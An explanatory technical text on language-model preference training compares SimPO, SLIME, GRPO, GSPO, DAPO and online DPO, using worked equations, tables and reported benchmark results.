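DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become than under the reference model, but a trained model writes text using only its own probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that the two often disagree. Among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the chosen answer a lower average log-probability per token in almost half. They therefore made this average the reward:

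$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is the target margin.

Every extra token makes an answer's total log-probability more negative. Without dividing by length, a long chosen answer therefore starts at a disadvantage, and training compensates by making long text more probable in general. Meng and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. SimPO's win rate, adjusted for length, was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without the division, the model began to write long, repetitive answers and its win rate fell to 11.9%. Setting $\gamma = 0$ instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

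SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ is soft, so pairs that reach it still produce updates. The weight on each update is $\sigma(\gamma - \text{margin})$, which behaves like DPO's weight except that it equals one half when the margin is $\gamma$ rather than when the margin is zero. A hard margin, such as SLiC's hinge, stops the updates once a pair reaches it. In SimPO's experiments, raising $\gamma$ made the policy rank more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped, and SimPO reports that this can eventually make the model degenerate.

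### A wider margin and a less likely answer

The table shows two ways training could widen the margin between two answers of 100 tokens each from 0.4 to 1.6. Here $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the values Meng and colleagues used for the base version of Llama 3 8B.

| State of the pair | Average log-probability, chosen | Average log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
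| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −0.7 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Both fall | −1.1 | −1.9 | 1.6 | 0.44 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last one the total log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen from −80 to −110, making the answer about 10 trillion times less probable.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why training often leads there. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. A small SimPO update moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the two averages change roughly in proportion to

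$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

If the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 9 and their dot product is 5, the chosen answer's average log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4. The margin grows by 3 while both answers become less probable.

The dot product tends to be large when two answers share many tokens, because a change that lowers the probability of one also lowers that of the other. Yuan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with DPO to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen label gained probability when the answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative". When both answers continued with the same words, the chosen label lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. On Reddit summaries, SimPO lowered the average log-probability of both the chosen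 and the rejected answers.

When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, the harm depends on which answers gain probability instead. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they study it mainly with DPO. They trained Llama 3 8B on one prompt at a time to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

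They found a more serious case when they trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved to harmful answers. The model had generated all these answers itself shortly before training. Sampling pairs from the initial policy therefore doesn't prevent displacement, though the experiment didn't test pairs that are updated as the policy changes.

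### SLIME's three terms

The loss that Afanasyev and Iov designed is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\lambda_w \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\big[\,\text{softplus}(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta)^{p}\,\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lambda_d\, \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\; \sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

The anchor, $\mathcal{L}_w$, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.1. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a hard margin with a fine-tuning term.

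The token penalty, $\mathcal{L}_l$, keeps tokens of the rejected answer from becoming extremely unlikely. Afanasyev and Iov argue that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing every token in them can damage the model's grammar and reasoning. The penalty uses softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of $\max(0,z)$. With $\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$, the penalty is 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.40 for one with probability 0.29, and about 21 for one with probability 0.01. SLIME averages the penalties over the rejected answer and multiplies the result by 0.1.

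The distance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$, depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two log-probabilities. It multiplies a hard margin, $m_h = 1.5$, by a soft gate centred on $m_s = 1.0$. The gate's steepness is $\kappa = 2.5$, and $\lambda_d = 1$. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss pushes the gap to widen.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Hard factor | Soft gate | Distance loss | Push |
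|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.924 | 1.386 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of this term shrinks as the gap widens, is still 0.22 just below the hard margin of 1.5, and is zero beyond it. Afanasyev and Iov nevertheless write that the combination avoids the vanishing gradients of a pure hard margin. Beyond the margin, only the anchor and the token penalty still act, and both raise probabilities.

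Afanasyev and Iov define the gap $\Delta$ in two incompatible ways. In the main text it is the difference between total log-probabilities, but in the appendix it is the difference between per-token averages. For two answers of 200 tokens, a total gap of 1.5 makes the chosen answer about 4.5 times as probable as the rejected one, while an average gap of 1.5 is a total gap of 300. If $\Delta$ is a total, a modest difference in length could put a pair far outside the range in which the soft gate matters. If $\Delta$ is an average, a chosen answer averaging −0.8 needs a rejected answer averaging −2.3 to reach a gap of 1.5. That average corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.10, and the token penalty is already pushing the probability of such tokens back up.

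The per-token definition allows an estimate of the anchor's effect. In the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5, SLIME at a gap of zero changes the chosen answer's average in proportion to 1.29 × 4 − 1.19 × 5, or about −0.8, so the answer still loses probability. Just short of the hard margin, the figure is about +0.2, and the answer starts to gain. This estimate leaves out the token penalty, which would also help the chosen answer here by weakening the push against the rejected one. With a weight of 0.1, the anchor makes a fall in the chosen answer's probability less likely but does not rule it out.

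### The experiment

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 63,000 preference pairs. They used a third of the data for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for a single pass of DPO, SimPO or SLIME, updating small added matrices and the output layer instead of all the weights. They then scored the models on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult prompts with those of a fixed opponent and the score is the win rate in per cent.

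| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuning only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

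SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench with all three models, by a full point on Gemma. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher on Llama, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap on every model. The evidence for SLIME's lead over DPO therefore comes from MT-Bench, which Meng and colleagues had found poor at separating methods. SLIME only returned Qwen's MT-Bench score to about where it had been before fine-tuning, at 5.95.

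Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Arena-Hard as evidence that it unlearned good answers. This is possible, but they report no log-probabilities for the chosen answers, and the same model scored higher on MT-Bench than it had after fine-tuning. The SimPO settings could also have caused the collapse. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ fixes the target gap per token, but they give only $\gamma = 0.2$ and no $\beta$. The target would be 0.1 with $\beta = 2$ and 2 with $\beta = 0.1$. Meng and colleagues call tuning crucial and chose $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the learning rate separately for each model. Tuning $\beta$ is also difficult because, according to *ξ-DPO* (2026), a larger $\beta$ strengthens the updates on badly ranked pairs while weakening those on well-separated ones.

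To see which parts of SLIME matter, Afanasyev and Iov removed them one at a time on Gemma.

| Version of SLIME | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the token penalty | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

The anchor made the largest difference on MT-Bench, and without it SLIME scored about the same as DPO. The other parts are harder to judge because each result comes from one training run. Lowering the exponent $p$ from 2.5 to 2.0 reduced the MT-Bench score to 5.76, but lowering it further to 1.5 gave 5.86, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. The experiments also lack a baseline of DPO with an anchor, which would show whether SLIME needs its margins.

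In some earlier comparisons, anchored losses preserved mathematics accuracy but scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues tested two such losses, SLiC-HF and CPO, on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Before preference training, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, was 68.7%. It fell to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, but only to 66.6% with SLiC-HF and 67.4% with CPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 44.7%, DPO 40.3%, CPO 28.9% and SLiC-HF 26.9%. Afanasyev and Iov did not test SLIME on a separate mathematics benchmark.

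The SLIME experiment also covers only small models and one dataset, with the same hyperparameters for every model. It has no online baseline, so we can't tell from it whether sampling new answers during training would have helped more than the extra loss terms did.

### What would change with fresh answers

Afanasyev and Iov leave extending SLIME to on-policy sampling for future work. Like other pairwise losses, SLIME can use newly sampled answers, but some of its terms rely on assumptions about where the answers come from.

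The hard margin doesn't seem to require fixed pairs. In a single pass over the data, each pair is used only once, so the margin only skips pairs the policy already separates, and it could do the same with freshly sampled pairs. Its value of 1.5 might not suit fresh pairs, though, because a policy that has just generated both answers may give them similar average log-probabilities.

Anchoring on the chosen answer makes sense only if that answer is worth imitating. This is plausible for a curated dataset, but the better of two freshly sampled answers may still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the anchor can at least be text written by the model itself. They sampled eight summaries per document from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with a second model. Anchoring on the best sample gave a win rate of 85.5% against human-written summaries, compared with 86.2% for anchoring on the human-written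 summaries. When they used pairs written by other models, the summaries kept getting longer and training did not settle. The model's own samples were all drawn before this stage of training, though. The Meta experiment, described later, tests an anchor in online training.

The token penalty matters most when the pairs are fixed. Other models may have written the rejected answers, which can then contain many tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability. Training can also keep lowering an answer's probability long after the policy would have stopped generating it. Answers freshly sampled from the policy contain few such tokens, so the penalty would have much less effect.

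SimPO and SLIME have no reference model, so they may also rely on the fixed data to limit how far the policy moves. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that SimPO, apart from its length averaging and margin, corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün ran that form of reinforcement learning online on Reddit summaries. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every run over-optimised and none beat supervised fine-tuning, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. The bonus grows as the policy's answers become less probable, so it doesn't pull the policy back when it drifts. They suggest that fixed pairs and a fixed margin normally protect SimPO from this. They did not train with SimPO's pairwise loss on fresh pairs, so their result is a reason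 to be cautious about running SLIME online, but it doesn't test that setup.

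## GRPO and GSPO: learning from a fresh group of answers

Unlike SimPO and SLIME, which learn from stored answers, GRPO and GSPO learn from answers the policy generates during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO replaces PPO's value function, usually a network about as large as the policy, with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

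### One GRPO step

The sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ answers to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check gives each one a reward $r_i$. The group-relative advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.354.

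| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.13 |

Every token in an answer gets the answer's advantage. GRPO then maximises PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, minus a KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

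Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in answer $i$. At the first update after sampling, the policy still matches the sampling policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The update raises the log-probabilities of answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of answers 3 and 4.

DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. It made a single update after each round of sampling, so clipping had no effect. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder benchmark.

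Adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, just as it leaves Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged. In GRPO, multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages either. Rewards of 0.54, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.46 would give the same four advantages as in the table, even though the answers are almost equally good.

### Dividing by length and by the standard deviation

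GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length and each advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that both divisions bias training and proposes a version without them, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right").

The division by length means that a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. If an answer has an advantage of −1.13, each of its tokens gets a weight of about −0.0057 when the answer has 200 tokens, but only −0.00057 when it has 2,000. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

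*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes training concentrate on prompts that are almost decided, such as those with a 7–1 split between right and wrong answers. The table shows this effect for eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last two columns use a result from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). If the update is treated as a contrast between right and wrong answers, its strength equals the standard deviation with the division and the square of the standard deviation without it.

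| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Strength with division | Strength without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The update is still strongest for an evenly split group, although the single correct answer in the first row gets a large advantage. The division narrows the gap by raising the update for a prompt with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of the strength of the update for an evenly split group.

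Whether this is a flaw depends on how much weight hard prompts deserve. Without the division, training maximises the pass rate $p$, the share of answers that are correct. With the division and large groups, training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so a small gain in pass rate counts about 1.7 times as much at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 0.5$. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

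With graded rewards, GRPO can turn tiny differences in reward into large advantages. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the best of four nearly identical answers gets a larger advantage than the answer with a reward of 0.9 in the earlier example. If the reward model's errors are around 0.01, GRPO trains on this noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

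### Groups with identical rewards

If all answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing. This holds whether the answers are all right or all wrong. (A KL penalty would still pull the policy towards the reference model.) Rewards of 0 or 1 make such ties common. The probability that $G$ answers all get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

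With eight answers, this probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 66% at 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because more prompts get only correct answers.

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses dynamic sampling to deal with uniform groups. The system generates 16 answers to each prompt, discards every group that is all right or all wrong, and samples new prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This requires generating more answers, but the model reached the same score with less training. The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and added their changes to GRPO one at a time, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024, a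 set of 30 competition problems.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token in the group the same weight, whatever the answer's length | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, though it was added last and might have contributed less on its own. The change just above it in the table, which addresses the length bias that Dr. GRPO also targets, added only one point but made training more stable.

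Discarding uniform groups can also throw away useful information. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models as agents, which complete a task over many turns by acting and observing the results. Adding dynamic sampling to GRPO improved the models' mathematics scores but lowered the average over all tasks from 46.2 to 42.7. They attribute the drop to discarding groups in which every attempt fails. Early in training, many attempts fail because the model writes its actions in the wrong format, and an additional penalty for bad formatting trains it to stop. A filter based only on task success removes these groups, even when the format penalty gives their answers different rewards.

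An alternative form of dynamic sampling keeps the prompt and draws more answers until there is at least one success and one failure. To find the expected number of draws, take the first answer. With probability $p$ it is a success, and the first failure then takes another $1/(1-p)$ draws on average. With probability $1-p$ it is a failure, and the first success takes another $1/p$ draws. In total,

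$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} \;=\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

| Pass rate | Expected draws until both outcomes appear | Chance that a group of 16 is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 20.1 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 85% |

The last column shows why a fixed group size neglects hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.01, DAPO would discard the prompt 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection and proposes sampling more answers for harder prompts so that they also produce a training signal.

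A pairwise loss needs mixed outcomes as much as GRPO does, since two answers with the same reward give no preference. One success and one failure are enough to form a pair, but they are less adequate for estimating an advantage, because keeping only groups that contain a success makes a hard prompt look easier than it is. For example, if a prompt has a pass rate of 0.05 and groups have eight answers, any group with mixed outcomes has a pass rate of at least 0.125. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of at most 2.65, whereas the true pass rate would give it 4.36. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group-relative advantages systematically undervalue correct answers to hard prompts in this way, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

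### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a change to the importance ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, kept GRPO's advantages but replaced the separate token ratios with a single ratio for each answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

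This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping limits. The logarithm of $s_i$ is the change in the answer's average log-probability per token since sampling, and SimPO's reward uses the same average. GSPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

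and therefore keeps or drops whole answers, where GRPO keeps or drops single tokens.

The Qwen team set $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.0003 and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.0004 for GSPO, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. An answer of four tokens might have ratios of 1.30, 0.85, 1.05 and 0.90, whose geometric mean is 1.011. If the answer has a positive advantage, GRPO drops the first token, because 1.30 is above 1.27, and weights the others by their own ratios. GSPO drops the whole answer, because 1.011 is above 1.0004. If the advantage is negative, both methods keep all four tokens, but GRPO weights each by its own ratio and GSPO weights each by 1.011.

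GSPO's range is so narrow because $s_i$ is an average over the tokens in an answer. In an answer of thousands of tokens, increases and decreases in token probability mostly cancel out, and a small change in the average still means a large change in the probability of the whole answer. At the upper limit of 1.0004, an answer of 1,000 tokens is 1.49 times as probable as when the policy generated it, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is about 55 times as probable. With GRPO's usual limit of 0.2, GSPO would hardly ever clip, since the 1,000-token answer could become about $10^{79}$ times as probable before being clipped.

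These limits are also much smaller than the margins in pairwise losses. With the settings quoted earlier for Llama 3 8B, SimPO's target is a gap of 0.5 between the two answers' average log-probabilities. In one round of sampling, GSPO lets a good answer's average rise by about 0.0004 and a bad one's fall by about 0.0003 before it drops them from the update. Two answers that started with equal averages would need about 700 rounds to reach SimPO's target. A margin loss applied to GSPO's samples would need a much smaller target, or would need to build up its margin over many rounds and many different answers.

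### Why Qwen moved away from token ratios

Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling. An importance ratio corrects for old samples only when averaged over many draws from the same distribution. GRPO applies a ratio to each token, but has only one draw from each next-token distribution. They say this adds noise, which accumulates over long answers and can cause a collapse that can't be reversed even by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. Since the reward is given to the whole answer, they conclude that the correction should also be applied to the whole answer.

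The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after a single update. A token's probability can jump because the token passes through different experts. To train such models with GRPO, the team had relied on Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen under the sampling policy and reuses them during the update. Routing Replay takes extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without it, because an answer's average probability changes much less than the probabilities of its tokens.

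In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues made four updates per round of sampling on a fine-tuned version of this model. GSPO learned faster than GRPO with Routing Replay and scored higher on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of the tokens as GRPO did. They take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. They also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models.

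The argument about importance sampling is less convincing than the results. The true correction for an old answer is the ratio of its probabilities, without the root. For the 1,000-token answer at the upper limit, that ratio is 1.49, but GSPO multiplies the gradient by only 1.0004, so it hardly corrects for old samples. It does weight all tokens in an answer equally, and its clipping removes answers whose probabilities have changed too much.

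### Clipping without importance weights

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, tested whether importance weights matter. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with answers that were several updates old. GRPO-style training with a clipping range of 0.2 did almost equally well with and without the weights. Plain REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method with neither importance weights nor clipping, collapsed. Widening the clipping range to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the answers came from the initial policy.

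They then repeated the comparison for GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with mathematics problems and a clipping range of 0.0006 below and 0.0008 above. The learning curves with and without importance weights mostly overlapped. Yao and colleagues call this result preliminary, but it is expected, because weights so close to 1 can hardly change an update. Both versions used clipping, so the test doesn't show directly that GSPO needs it. That part of the conclusion is based on the smaller GRPO runs.

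Their explanation of these results leads back to pairwise losses. Let $h_i$ be the log-ratio of answer $i$, measured against the policy at the start of the step. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ satisfies $r_i - \tau h_i = r_j - \tau h_j$ for every pair of answers. This is the relation behind DPO, with known rewards in place of preferences. One can train towards it by minimising a squared error over all pairs in the group:

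$$\sum_{i<j}\big[(r_i - r_j) - \tau\,(h_i - h_j)\big]^2$$

This loss closely resembles IPO, except that its target, $(r_i - r_j)/\tau$, depends on the difference in rewards instead of being the same for every pair.

At the start of the step, all log-ratios are zero, so the loss pushes the two answers in each pair apart in proportion to the difference between their rewards. For the answer with reward 0.9 in the first example, the differences from the other three are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. They add up to 1.6, which is four times 0.4, the answer's reward minus the group mean. The same relation holds for every answer, so the first update on this pairwise loss is the group-relative update, up to a constant and without GRPO's two divisions. At least one pairwise loss can therefore be combined with group-relative advantages without conflict.

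The two methods differ from the second update on. Like IPO, the pairwise loss produces smaller updates as the policy approaches the loss's target, while the group-relative update keeps changing the policy in the same direction until something stops it, which in GRPO is usually clipping.

The derivation makes no assumption about which policy generated the answers, so Yao and colleagues call the method off-policy. But it doesn't guarantee a good result from every dataset. In their example, three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data, so the mean reward is 0.58. The second answer gets a total push of 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 and the best one only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, so the policy converges to the second-best answer. Clipping or otherwise limiting the updates helps with such data, as does giving more weight to good answers.

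### Later tests of whole-answer clipping

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a team that includes several of GSPO's researchers, defends token ratios as long as the policy stays close to the one that wrote the answers. It writes each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The full ratio of the answer is the product of these terms, which is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ if the $\delta_t$ are small enough. Training on token ratios then approximates training on the whole answer. For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0004$, the approximation gives 1.40 and the exact value is 1.49. With $\delta_t = 0.004$, the approximation gives 5 and the exact value is 54.

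The policy being trained can differ from the sampling policy even before the first update. Developers usually generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may even select different experts. The Qwen researchers tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model, using lower numerical precision for generation than for training. When they removed the weight that corrects for this mismatch, training collapsed quickly. This limits the finding of Yao and colleagues, who tested the weight that corrects for older answers. Importance weights may be unnecessary when answers are slightly old but still necessary when the two programs compute different probabilities.

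Once the team made several updates per round, stable training needed both clipping and Routing Replay. They clipped at the token level and left a comparison with whole-answer clipping for later. They also found that dividing by length lowered performance, although GSPO's gradient includes that division.

Direct comparisons of GSPO and GRPO have favoured GSPO, by varying amounts. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), GSPO's best AIME 2024 score was 32.25 and GRPO's was 31.25 when answers were one step old. When answers were eight steps old, the scores were 31.46 for GSPO and 30.17 for GRPO. These gaps of about one point are small for a test of 30 problems. According to the paper, averaging over tokens also smooths out isolated fluctuations but doesn't remove the mismatch in routing or software, so Routing Replay can still be useful alongside GSPO.

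Averaging also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when GSPO clips an answer, it discards the sound tokens too, while large changes in one part of an answer can cancel out in the average and escape clipping. *HISPO* (2026) compromises by computing ratios for segments of an answer. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that clipping is also one-sided. If a bad answer has become more probable since sampling, GSPO doesn't clip it, and the high ratio strengthens the update that lowers its probability. GRPO has the same asymmetry for single tokens.

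The agent experiments of Wang and colleagues show most clearly what whole-answer clipping contributes. GSPO averaged 52.3 over their tasks, 13% above GRPO, although it was slightly worse on Sokoban, a puzzle game. They weighted all tokens equally, so their version of GSPO did not divide by length as the original does. Performance was sensitive to the clipping range. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a first narrowing of the range raised the success rate by 3.4 points, but a second narrowing by the same factor lowered it by 9.9.

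Wang and colleagues also tried CISPO and SAPO, two methods that limit or reduce the weight of tokens outside the clipping range instead of dropping them. Both improved quickly and then collapsed, mainly because training kept lowering the probability of bad answers that had already become much less probable. They then dropped any answer with a negative advantage whose average log-probability had fallen past a set limit. This rule is the lower half of GSPO's clipping, applied to methods that otherwise use token ratios, and it was enough to stop the collapse in these runs. The success rate on ALFWorld rose from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% for SAPO, compared with 78.6% for GSPO.

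## The Meta experiment: how often the training data is refreshed

Comparisons of DPO with GRPO usually change both the loss and the source of the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied the two separately. They kept the DPO loss and changed $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. They then compared fully online DPO with GRPO.

### Earlier work on online DPO

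*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, had tested online DPO more than a year earlier. At each step, the policy wrote two answers, a larger language model picked the better one, and the researchers updated the policy on that pair with the DPO loss. The policy's parameters affect both which answers are sampled and the loss on them, but the researchers differentiated only the loss and treated the sampled answers as fixed data.

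On Reddit summaries, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters preferred the online model's summary in 63.7% of comparisons and the offline model's in 7.7%, with the rest tied. IPO and SLiC also did much better online. But online DPO also had the advantage of new judgements from a model much larger than the policy, whereas offline DPO learned from stored human preferences. The DeepMind experiment of May 2024 removed this advantage by training the labelling model on the same fixed pairs, and a gap remained.

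### One model and two tasks

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. One task was mathematics, with about 260,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection. A program compared the model's final answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For DPO, the researchers randomly picked one correct and one wrong answer from those sampled for each problem. They skipped problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and such problems give GRPO no signal either.

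The other task was chat. The prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed the pair.

In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers, so a poor offline result can't be due to answers from unrelated models. In the DeepMind experiment, pairs like these, close to the starting policy, were among the best for offline training.

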